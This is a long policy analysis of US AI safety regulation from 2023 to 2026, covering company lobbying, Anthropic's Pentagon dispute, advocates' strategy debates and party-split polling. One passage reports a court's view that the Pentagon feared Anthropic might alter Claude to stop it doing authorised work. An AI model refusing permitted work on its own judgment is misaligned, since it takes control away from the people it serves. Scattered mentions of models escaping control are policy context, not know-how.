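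Cruz asked Altman about government approval, which is different from testing, and worded the question so that few witnesses would have said yes. Tech Policy Press, the site that Hendrix edits, was therefore unfair to Altman when it introduced its transcript by writing that he had called it disastrous to make developers vet their systems before release. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good." He also told Klobuchar that he favoured regulation based on risk. But when Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, he said he didn't think so, though it could be helpful.

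Altman explained his change of mind by saying that he had learned more about how the world works and was "more afraid that it could go too far". As an example, he said OpenAI often had to launch products late in the European Union because of the approval process. Such delays do hurt users, and a person can honestly change his mind after seeing them.

Altman's prepared statement makes the change harder to defend, though. In 2023 he had proposed licensing only systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, and was unsure when they would come. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told senators that OpenAI was now confident of reaching that milestone during Trump's term, which put the systems he had wanted to license less than four years away. He asked for investment in data centres, chips and energy. He also said that OpenAI tested its models "relentlessly", but did not propose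 that anyone check this testing.

### Anthropic's conflict with the administration

Anthropic's differences with the administration became public in June 2025. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and Dario Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted Congress to set a national transparency standard instead. When the White House published the Action Plan in July, Anthropic praised its support for data centres and safety testing. But in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* it wrote that strict export controls and transparency standards "remain crucial next steps". Earlier that month, the administration had said it would let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China.

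In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state bills that he thought would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most of AI policy and had backed state rules only because Congress had not acted. Vance and Andreessen had made the same charge against all the leading labs in 2024, but by now Anthropic was the only one still giving Sacks much reason to make it.

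The more serious quarrel was over a $200 million contract that Anthropic had signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed.

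In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The designation allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it on defence work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said respected similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

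The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier with strong objections might interfere. Anthropic argues that it was entitled to set limits on its own product, and that the government punished it for saying so. The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it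 was considering further review.

The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms and bought from other suppliers, as any customer can. It is harder to see why it also had to keep contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Even so, the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and only indirectly about Anthropic's views on regulation.

### Money for campaigns

People on both sides also began to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC. This kind of political committee may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws, and supports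 candidates of either party who agree. Chalfant (2026) noted in *Debatable* that the group backed five House Democrats in one week of April 2026.

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First, the main group on the other side, to help candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson also led the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections and had set aside about $65 million for them by the same month.

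Leading the Future first set out to defeat Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress. Bores had written a state safety law for frontier developers, and groups allied with Public First spent money to help him. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Carson's organisation had all signed the appeal for a permanent AI Safety Institute in October 2024, but little more than a year later some of the same people were paying for opposing campaigns.

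Both sides say they want federal rules. Nathan Leamer, who runs the Leading the Future affiliate Build American AI, told Chalfant that the country needed a national framework with an "appropriate level of public oversight". He called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping the people who build it at a distance. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, replied that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Leamer is right that officials need the companies' knowledge, but that does not explain why the companies' executives and investors should also help choose the officials.

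The donations are useful evidence because they cost money. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so this doesn't prove what the company wanted. Still, if OpenAI had hoped for strict state laws, it would be odd for its president to help pay for a campaign against them.

### Had they only ever wanted narrow rules?

One explanation for the companies' apparent change is that they had only ever wanted narrow rules. If so, their early requests should look modest on a close reading, and they should have opposed anything broader from the start.

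This describes Google well. Google opposed a new agency in 2023 and has consistently preferred voluntary standards and rules for particular uses of AI. This explains less about Anthropic, which once wanted the government to require outside testing before release and later made that depend on further evidence.

OpenAI is the difficult case. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that he had believed Altman at the time but "probably shouldn't have", and pointed to OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. But OpenAI had asked, in writing as well as in testimony, for licensing of companies that build the most capable models, which is not a narrow rule. Marcus may be right that OpenAI never expected to get it. If so, OpenAI was insincere, which is a different charge from having wanted only narrow rules.

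On the companies' newer proposals, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, from April 2026, similarly says that executives can suggest sweeping policies they know will probably fail "and still claim they warned Washington". That could also apply to Altman's 2023 call for an agency, although several senators liked the idea then, so he was taking some risk that Congress would agree.

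### Did competition make restraint too expensive?

A company that might lose its lead has more reason to resist delay. If competition drove the change, companies should have opposed rules more as their rivals caught up, but stayed open to rules that slowed everyone equally.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Lehane wrote in OpenAI's submission that R1 showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He argued that state laws would help China because officials could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

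Fear of falling behind competitors does not explain the companies' requests well. A binding federal law would have applied to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, so none would have fallen behind the others. OpenAI had asked for something like that in 2023, but in 2025 it wanted a voluntary scheme instead. Fear of China could explain the preference, since Chinese companies would still have escaped such a law, but OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047 five months before DeepSeek released R1.

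Anthropic faced the same competitive pressure against restraint but drew a different conclusion from R1. Its researchers found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the asker's purpose was obviously malicious. Anthropic took this as a reason for the government to test foreign and American models quickly.

### Did they follow power?

If companies follow power, they should change their positions when the government does, in the direction it prefers, and change them again if its mood shifts. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thought that following power was the most likely reason for Altman's reversal. He guessed that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes", and expected the mood to change again.

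In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their support for licences, and Google became openly dismissive of the attention paid to risk. All the companies needed the government's help. OpenAI wanted friendlier copyright rules and quick approval for a data centre project it valued at $500 billion, while Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump.

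The companies renewed their calls for regulation in 2026 under the same president, so their message changed without a change of party. By then, however, Trump himself had set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Altman was again in broad agreement with the administration in power. That September, he called the review of OpenAI's next model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

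But this explanation dates OpenAI's position too late, since the company opposed SB 1047 while Biden was still president. The election seems to have made OpenAI bolder about a preference it already had. It had argued that safety rules belonged to the federal government, and after the election it asked the federal government to block the states' rules and replace them with only a voluntary scheme.

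Anthropic is the clearest exception. It flattered the administration in its submission and reduced its demands, but later supported state legislation, opposed chip sales to China and refused the Pentagon's terms. If every lab simply followed power, Anthropic would have stopped opposing the administration well before February 2026.

### Did they fear retaliation?

A frightened company has no reason to announce its fear, so there is little written evidence of it. But if fear explains the companies' behavior, we would expect them to have said less about safety, the administration to have punished one that did not, and the others to have then said even less.

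The companies had reason to be cautious when they were writing their submissions in March 2025, because Trump was signing orders against law firms that had worked for his opponents. The administration's later treatment of Anthropic showed that an AI company could suffer for defying it, and the California ruling supports calling at least part of that treatment retaliation. But the treatment came almost a year after the submissions, so it can't have caused them. It also didn't silence the other labs, which were asking for regulation again later in 2026.

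OpenAI and Google asked for benefits, including a federal override of state laws and limits on developers' liability. Fear may have made it easier for them to drop the subject of licences, but it does not explain why they asked for so much, since a frightened company could have protected itself by saying very little.

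## Why do some safety advocates call 2023 and 2024 a missed window?

After the 2024 election, advocates of AI safety policy began to publish explanations of what had gone wrong, many of them on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss strategy. Some blame the election, while others blame the advocates for pushing binding rules too early or relying on one party. Critics of the industry reply that the companies' support was never solid.

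Most of these explanations assume that events could have gone differently. To test that, it helps to ask which law would have had to pass, whether it had the votes, and whether it would have survived Trump's first year back in office. Most federal bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024, so at least nine Republicans had to agree. Republicans also controlled the House.

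### The election and the plan of 2024

The essay series *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes what its author understood to be the plan of AI safety researchers and advocates in mid-2024. They would first buy time, mainly by persuading companies to make further scaling depend on safety tests. They would then use moderately powerful AI systems to speed up safety research, and turn the results into technical and political solutions. The plan's supporters assumed that no government would halt AI development in the near future, and hoped instead that companies would promise to continue only while the tests looked safe.

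This required companies to keep such promises and governments to stay willing to support them. The author now thinks neither is likely. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with looser ones, and many other companies' policies said nothing about withdrawing a model. Anthropic loosened its own policy in 2026. On election night in 2024, the author decided that AI governance had become much harder. The new administration then opposed or revoked many of the policies that had looked promising.

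*Have we already lost?* still does not conclude that the cause is lost. Its third part notes that the American public remains very sceptical of AI and large technology companies, and that most government testing institutes and company safety teams still exist. The risks have also become easier to demonstrate. For instance, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at exploiting weaknesses in software.

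The election cannot explain why the companies' promises were weak, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their looser policies while Biden was president. The LessWrong post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* shows that the promises were also poorly matched. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence before it did. Google DeepMind's policy let it take into account whether rivals had similar models with few safeguards, so it could treat a careless competitor as a reason to go ahead.

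The post suggests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have agreed on one independent set of tests and a common threshold for stopping, but that three companies probably would not have been enough. On the research group Epoch AI's index of model abilities, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. An agreement without Meta and xAI would have required the most cautious companies to stop while the others caught up.

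If Kamala Harris had won in November 2024, she would presumably have kept Biden's order, so developers would have kept reporting their test results and the AI Safety Institute would have kept its name. But she would almost certainly have faced a Republican Senate. Democrats lost seats in West Virginia and Montana, which Trump carried by about 20 points or more, and those two losses alone would have ended their majority. Cruz would have chaired the Commerce Committee, as he did under Trump.

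Because of the election, safety advocates lost a friendly administration and the only binding federal duty on frontier developers, a reporting requirement. Congress was not about to pass a licensing law or mandatory safety standards, so the election did not take those away. Even the reporting requirement would have lasted only until a president who disliked it took office.

### Rules before institutions

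Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also works for the AI policy think tank KIRA, blamed the advocates' strategy. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), published a month after the election, he argued that they had tried to do more than the window allowed.

His argument starts with the advocates' attempt to regulate dangers that did not exist yet. The models of 2023 could not run a large cyberattack or escape their operators. Rules against such dangers impose paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefits come years later and may go unnoticed. To win support anyway, advocates had to describe frightening scenarios. They usually added that any single scenario was unlikely, but officials in short meetings remembered only the scenario.

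Leicht gives the example of biological weapons. Some decision-makers came to believe that AI-assisted pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had relied on that threat lost credibility.

Leicht also thought the push for binding rules had attracted damaging allies and created lasting opponents. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, for example, which let opponents present the bill as an attempt to slow AI down to protect actors' jobs. The bill's critics kept up their opposition after Wiener made concessions, and Leicht expected them to be quicker and more effective next time because they now knew one another and had tested their arguments.

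He concluded that advocates should have concentrated on building, funding and protecting government bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, which had gained expertise and respect without provoking much opposition. He thought officials would listen to these bodies when the dangers became concrete and another window opened.

Later events support part of Leicht's argument. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen's firm, is the kind of organised opposition he had predicted. His point about biological weapons holds up less well, because within four months of his essay Anthropic was warning the White House about the same danger. The advocates' warnings were early rather than false, but Leicht's complaint was that early warnings are politically damaging.

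The timing of the Republican turn is a bigger problem for Leicht's argument. Andreessen was attacking licences in June 2023, and Trump promised that December to repeal Biden's order. Wiener didn't introduce SB 1047 until February 2024, so the fight over it can't have caused either. The fight also didn't stop California from enacting SB 53 a year later, though Leicht could fairly answer that SB 53 is far from the comprehensive legislation he had in mind.

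His alternative was also partly tested by the Senate bill on the AI Safety Institute. At least four Republican senators backed the bill, so with every Democrat in favour it needed up to five more votes. An earlier committee vote might have left time to find them. But Cruz objected to the institute itself, so dropping SB 1047 would not have addressed his objection.

Of the federal laws that people say they missed, this one was the easiest to pass and would have changed the least. It might have given the institute more staff and a more secure budget, and Leicht expected such gains to matter most in the next window. But the institute survived 2025 without the law, and the bill would not have given anyone the power to stop a dangerous release.

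### A cause without a party

Leicht returned to the subject in 2025, after Vance's speech to the Paris summit, and explained in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* why the methods safety advocates used in 2023 had stopped working. Politicians at the time knew little about AI and were happy to admit it, and advocates could offer them a warning and the best experts. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met prominent advocates several times, and his government founded the first AI safety institute and held the first international summit on the subject.

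By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though they overestimated how much they knew. They also no longer saw the experts as neutral advisers. An aide could find an expert's position on SB 1047 with a single search.

After that, advocates needed ordinary political power, and Leicht found that they had little. Voters tell pollsters that they favour safety rules, but they do not rank AI safety among the issues they care about most. Neither party had adopted the cause. Leicht wrote that it was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but that Democrats did not care enough about it that they would enact it when they next won. He noted that they had said little about Vance's speech and that few of them had tried to protect the AI Safety Institute.

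The last possibility was "Secret Congress", a nickname for the deals that both parties make on subjects the public is not watching. Such deals work only when a policy carries little political risk for either side, since otherwise one of them can gain by publicizing it. Leicht thought AI safety carried too much risk, because Republicans associated it with Biden, regulation and losing to China.

The institute bill is a good test of this claim. It was cheap and voluntary and had sponsors from both parties, yet it failed. Its failure supports what Leicht wrote in 2025 but weakens what he wrote in 2024. If even this bill could not pass through a quiet deal, an early focus on institutions would have met much of the same resistance.

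Leicht warned advocates not to rename AI safety "AI security" while asking for all the same policies, because politicians would see through it. Leicht also warned against pursuing quick wins that would tie them to unpopular laws, for example through another fight over a bill like California's SB 1047.

The advice about names fits what happened to the AI Safety Institute, since Lutnick changed its work as well as its name. The advice about California is harder to judge. Wiener ignored it and got SB 53 passed later that year, but Sacks then blamed Anthropic for the wave of state bills, so the win did some of the political damage that Leicht feared.

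### Too few Republicans and too few lobbyists

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, concluded from his own lobbying of Congress that advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties for every bill they endorsed. Many of them had instead taken their proposals to the Biden administration, which could act without Congress.

Green-Lowe thought this was a bad trade. Biden's order would have reduced catastrophic risk only a little, because a company could report that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. Advocates would still have needed Congress to pass further measures, and going around Congress made that less likely.

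Green-Lowe also complained that the movement put too many of its people into research. He estimated that American AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and he wanted to reverse the ratio. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI had a combined 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, although many worked on other matters. Green-Lowe's group spent most of that year hiring its ten-person team. He thought the main obstacle was that companies profit from releasing models early and bear little of the cost if something goes wrong. In his view, more research would not change that, but a law might, for example by requiring developers of billion-dollar models to get a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before release.

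Defenders of the order reasonably answer that Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything soon, so an executive order appealed to anyone who thought time was short. A company that has to report bad test results also has a reason to fix the problem first, even if nobody can block the release.

Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI and is now independent, makes the charge of partisanship more bluntly. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that a more principled attitude to truth-seeking a decade ago would have made people in AI governance "less likely to throw in with the Democrats in a way that alienated MAGA". The remark is an aside in a post about a research organisation that withdrew a job offer because of his political statements, in which he argues that a right-winger on the staff would be an asset. He gives no evidence about particular bills or meetings.

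One person who replied to Ngo thought that individual choices had mattered much less than he supposed. On this view, the American party system turns any sufficiently prominent issue into a partisan one, so advocates should try to delay AI's rise to prominence and pass what they can before then. If so, the advocates' contacts with Biden were a minor cause of the split over AI at most. But this does not explain why the split appeared as early as it did, since Trump promised to repeal Biden's order when few voters could have said what was in it.

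Some evidence suggests that Republicans were willing to listen. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes months of direct work with Republican policymakers, using approaches that "worked better than we initially expected". It also suggests that Republicans are less prone to loading every policy with unrelated goals, as Dean Ball complained the Biden administration did. Green-Lowe found in 2025 that Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn Trump's position. But politicians can be friendly in meetings without committing to anything, and none of this shows how they would have voted.

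The bills with sponsors from both parties are better evidence, and discouraging. Neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing proposal, Thune and Klobuchar's bill on testing standards, or either version of the institute bill. Republican sponsors may have been necessary, but they were clearly not enough to bring a bill to a vote.

Green-Lowe's advice might have worked better in the summer of 2023, before Biden signed his executive order on AI. Congress could have considered a short bill requiring developers of the largest models to report their test results on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The leading companies had just promised the White House that they would run such tests. Hawley and Young might have sponsored the bill, and Republicans did not yet have instructions from Trump or the party platform to oppose the idea.

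Such a law would have had a good chance of lasting. Opponents would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it through the normal process. Trump's officials could have neglected to enforce it, but companies would still have been breaking the law if they stopped reporting.

Congress would have had to agree on a new kind of regulation in about five months, while it was struggling to pass a budget. Schumer held his first forum in September 2023, and Young was already worried that Congress might go too far. House Republicans removed their own speaker in early October and took three weeks to choose another. Trump made his promise in December. The regulation was probably the most valuable federal law advocates could have hoped for, but I would be surprised if its chances were better than one in ten.

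### Whether there was an agreement to lose

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reviewed the same events in 2025 and saw little to regret. It describes the agreement between the companies and the government in 2023 as a "superficial consensus on guardrails". The companies said they wanted regulation when no binding rule was in prospect. The government's safety work was mostly voluntary at the time, and officials relied on companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI to help with tests and standards. Much of the industry later fought SB 1047, even though the duties it would have imposed were narrow. If that is right, advocates did not waste an agreement, because the companies had never made one that required them to give anything up.

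AI Now adds that the focus on extinction drew attention away from people already harmed by faulty or discriminatory systems, and that it brought officials closer to the companies they were supposed to oversee.

The AI Now Institute blames Democrats as well as Republicans and the companies. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they were "very concerned" about what SB 1047 would do to California's innovation economy. In AI Now's view, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, treated the government mainly as a helper of frontier AI companies in the contest with China in an October 2024 speech. Trump's victory then sped up a change that had already begun.

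The charge of insincerity fits OpenAI well but is less fair to Anthropic. Anthropic had offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it, though the AI Now Institute accuses the company of first coming out against the bill. AI Now is right that Amodei's final letter was hesitant, but a company that had only pretended to want regulation could have joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing the bill.

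Ngo makes a related criticism from inside the movement. He thinks the most important lesson of the past decade is how AI safety came to be "so heavily captured by AGI companies", meaning the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. In *What just happened?*, an essay in his series on the history of the field, he writes that people in the field rarely criticised those companies in public until recently. He includes himself, and thinks fear of alienating OpenAI once led him to downvote a critical forum post.

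AI Now doubts that the companies were sincere, whereas Ngo faults the advocates for not checking. His criticism can be true even if Altman meant what he told the Senate. Someone could have tested the companies by writing Altman's proposal into a bill in June 2023 and asking OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to endorse it by name. Hawley and Blumenthal came close to this with their licensing framework that September, but advocates did not use it that way. They got a clear answer only when SB 1047 came up for a vote, and by then the companies had more to lose and the politics had changed.

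Both houses of the legislature had passed SB 1047, so it needed only Newsom's signature. He gave his own reasons for vetoing it, but that would have been much harder if the companies' support had been firm and the leading developers OpenAI, Google and Meta had backed the bill in August 2024.

A strict Californian law would probably have lasted, because Trump could not cancel a state law as he cancelled Biden's executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the House Republicans' proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Californian law would have strengthened the case for the ban, though perhaps not enough to change the result.

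Of the safety bills that failed in this period, SB 1047 came closest to becoming law, and it would have done more about severe risks than any of the six federal bills that got through committee. This is awkward for Leicht, who thought the bill was a mistake, and for anyone who thinks the window was in Washington. Newsom and the heads of the AI companies could most easily have changed the outcome, and safety advocates had already done most of what they could.

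AI Now's explanation fits Congress less well. The leading companies all asked for a permanent AI Safety Institute, and Republican senators blocked it anyway. Some bills therefore failed for reasons unrelated to the companies' sincerity, although the request hardly proves that the companies wanted binding rules.

### Where the advice conflicts

Leicht and Green-Lowe disagree about whether pushing for a law creates opposition or reveals opposition that already exists. Leicht wanted advocates to save their strength, because each failed attempt leaves their opponents better organised. Green-Lowe answered that waiting gains nothing, because companies will fight any serious bill whenever it appears. Green-Lowe added that advocates get better at lobbying by doing it, and that if they waited, politicians would wonder why people who warned of disaster never proposed a law to prevent it.

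Both views have some evidence. Andreessen attacked licensing before anyone had written a bill, which supports Green-Lowe's view. But the large campaign funds came after the fights over state laws, and donors in 2025 already knew what they opposed. Waiting would not have avoided a fight with the industry, but the industry might have had less money behind it.

Leicht and the AI Now Institute also differ about allies. Leicht warned safety advocates not to ally with people worried about jobs or data centres, since they would share the blame for every clumsy law that resulted. The AI Now Institute thinks the narrow focus on future catastrophes was part of the problem, which implies that advocates should work with people AI is already harming. Leicht's approach would make it easier to work with Republicans who dislike regulation. The broader alliance would bring in more voters and make advocates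 less dependent on the companies, but it would probably make the subject more partisan.

Ngo doubts that advocates should have tried to win over the government at all. He lists four strategies that he thinks repeat the alignment community's past mistakes, and the first is trying to persuade the US government to take artificial general intelligence much more seriously. He also thinks the community trusts Anthropic too much, as it once trusted OpenAI.

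*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, written in reply to him, accepts some of his criticisms but rejects the one about government. It argues that public authority is one of the few ways to restrain a company like xAI, where safety-minded staff have little influence. It concedes that trusting Anthropic may turn out to be a mistake but finds no better plan. More broadly, it objects that people can fail because they are too few, not only because they underestimate their own strength. This also applies to 2023, when a few hundred researchers and lobbyists could bring an issue to the Senate's attention but could not supply nine Republican votes.

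The reply makes the stronger argument about government, because the record of voluntary promises gives little reason to think that the companies would have restrained one another without a law. Ngo still raises a serious danger, which is that officials who come to believe in powerful AI may race to build it.

Leicht conceded in 2024 that how hard advocates should have pushed depends on whether they expected another chance. If they believed 2023 and 2024 were the only opportunity to pass the rules they thought necessary, they were right to try for binding law, and he wrote that they should arguably "have gone more all in". His advice to be patient assumes that AI will become dangerous gradually and that smaller accidents along the way will persuade people to act. He acknowledged that some serious scholars expect sudden jumps instead, and that his argument is weaker if they are right.

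A few months later, Leicht sounded less sure of the gradual path. He wrote in 2025 that AI might go well until it went very badly, and that waiting for a serious accident was not a compelling strategy because the first one could be a catastrophe. In May 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with overwhelming support would not produce working regulations until about October 2027, and that building such support from scratch could push the date to 2030.

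The companies asked for regulation again in 2026, so 2023 and 2024 were not the last time Washington would pay attention. Advocates could not have known that when they chose their strategy. They also did not need to be certain it was their last chance. If the next one was likely to come only after the models had become dangerous, it made sense to accept a weaker law and some political damage to have rules in place before then.

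## Did voters and members of Congress split along party lines?

Leicht was describing politicians when he wrote in 2025 that AI safety had become "Dem-coded". Most Republican voters still told pollsters that they wanted the government to regulate AI, though the majorities were usually smaller than among Democrats. The two parties' voters differed more over whom they trusted to regulate it, and their answers shifted when the presidency passed to the other party.

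In July 2024, when the Republican Party adopted its promise to repeal Biden's order, its leaders already opposed the order more than their voters did. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) describes a poll in which only 43 per cent of Republicans favoured repeal, 20 points more than among Democrats. Just 3 per cent of Trump voters wanted to eliminate AI regulation entirely.

### Polls on concern, rules and trust

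The nonpartisan Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025. In 2023, the figures were 46 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans.

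The parties' voters therefore converged while their leaders moved apart. But Republican concern was falling and Democratic concern was rising, so the equal figures may only mark the point where the two trends crossed. Pew's question is also about daily life, and it doesn't distinguish people who worry about fake videos from people who worry about biological weapons.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey from April and May 2025 that asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty-eight per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans chose the rules. Gallup did not ask which rules they meant. Only 54 per cent of all respondents thought the government should write rules for AI companies, about as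 many as wanted the companies to write shared rules together.

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, expected a partisan divide when they asked about strict government regulation of AI. They concluded that the parties were "of one mind", which somewhat overstates the agreement, since 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans were in favour. They also asked one of the few questions about severe risk, and 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity.

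The gap was wider in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey from early 2026. Seventy-seven per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Trump was president by then, which gave Democrats an extra reason to criticize the government and Republicans a reason not to, but a majority of Republicans still criticized it.

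Trust depends much more on which party holds the presidency. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026 on whether people had confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Under Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence. Under Trump, 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats did. Republicans and Democrats had almost identical views of the companies in 2024, but Democrats have since become more distrustful and Republicans less so.

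| Question | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall) | April–May 2025, national sample of adults | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026, 1,330 citizens | 77% | 53% | 24 |
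| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026, 5,119 adults | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026, 5,119 adults | 65% | 53% | 12 |

Voters of the party out of power may want AI regulated but not by the government in office, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a strong federal regulator. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36 per cent trusted the United States.

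### Polls by campaign groups

Groups that campaign for AI safety rules tend to report higher support and smaller gaps between the parties. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, from early 2025, describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In it, 74 per cent of each party favoured compulsory safety measures, with a government board approving advanced models before release.

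The same group surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Asked to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans chose standards. The wording favoured standards, which were described as preventing AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left users responsible for any illegal activity. Few Republican leaders wanted no regulation. Cruz, for example, wanted separate laws against specific harms, which the survey did not offer as a choice.

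Support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on how the group worded the question. The group called partisan differences "negligible", and on a simple question about a formal review before release, Republicans were slightly more favourable than Democrats, at 66 per cent to 64. But Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports support of 76 per cent among Democrats and 64 per cent among Republicans in the same poll. Its figure for overall support, 68 per cent, matches a version of the question that offered "light touch" regulation as the alternative. It seems that the parties differed little on the idea of review itself, but diverged when the question included a milder option.

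The Future of Life Institute, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing of AI models before release "to ensure they are safe" (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). It also found that 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block models that pose a national security threat.

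As reported, the first question includes the benefit of testing but not the burden. A voter could agree while imagining anything from the voluntary tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted in 2024 to a licence that takes a year to obtain. The second question is worded as if the model were known to be a threat, but most of the political argument is about who decides whether a model is a threat and on what evidence. Still, the 79 per cent is close to the 72 per cent of Republicans who backed mandatory safety testing in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Both figures are good evidence that Republicans do not object to testing in principle, but weaker evidence that they would defend a particular law once their own party attacked it.

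Two other surveys presented people with the opposing case. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than did not want it. The University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults the strongest arguments on each side before asking about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Seventy-five per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats supported the treaty.

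### Support without priority

A politician who ignores a policy that 80 per cent of voters like may lose no votes if those voters care more about prices or immigration. Most polls on AI cover no other issues, so they cannot show how voters would weigh AI against them. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters can easily call a plan important when they do not have to rank it against other issues, and job protection would be popular by itself.

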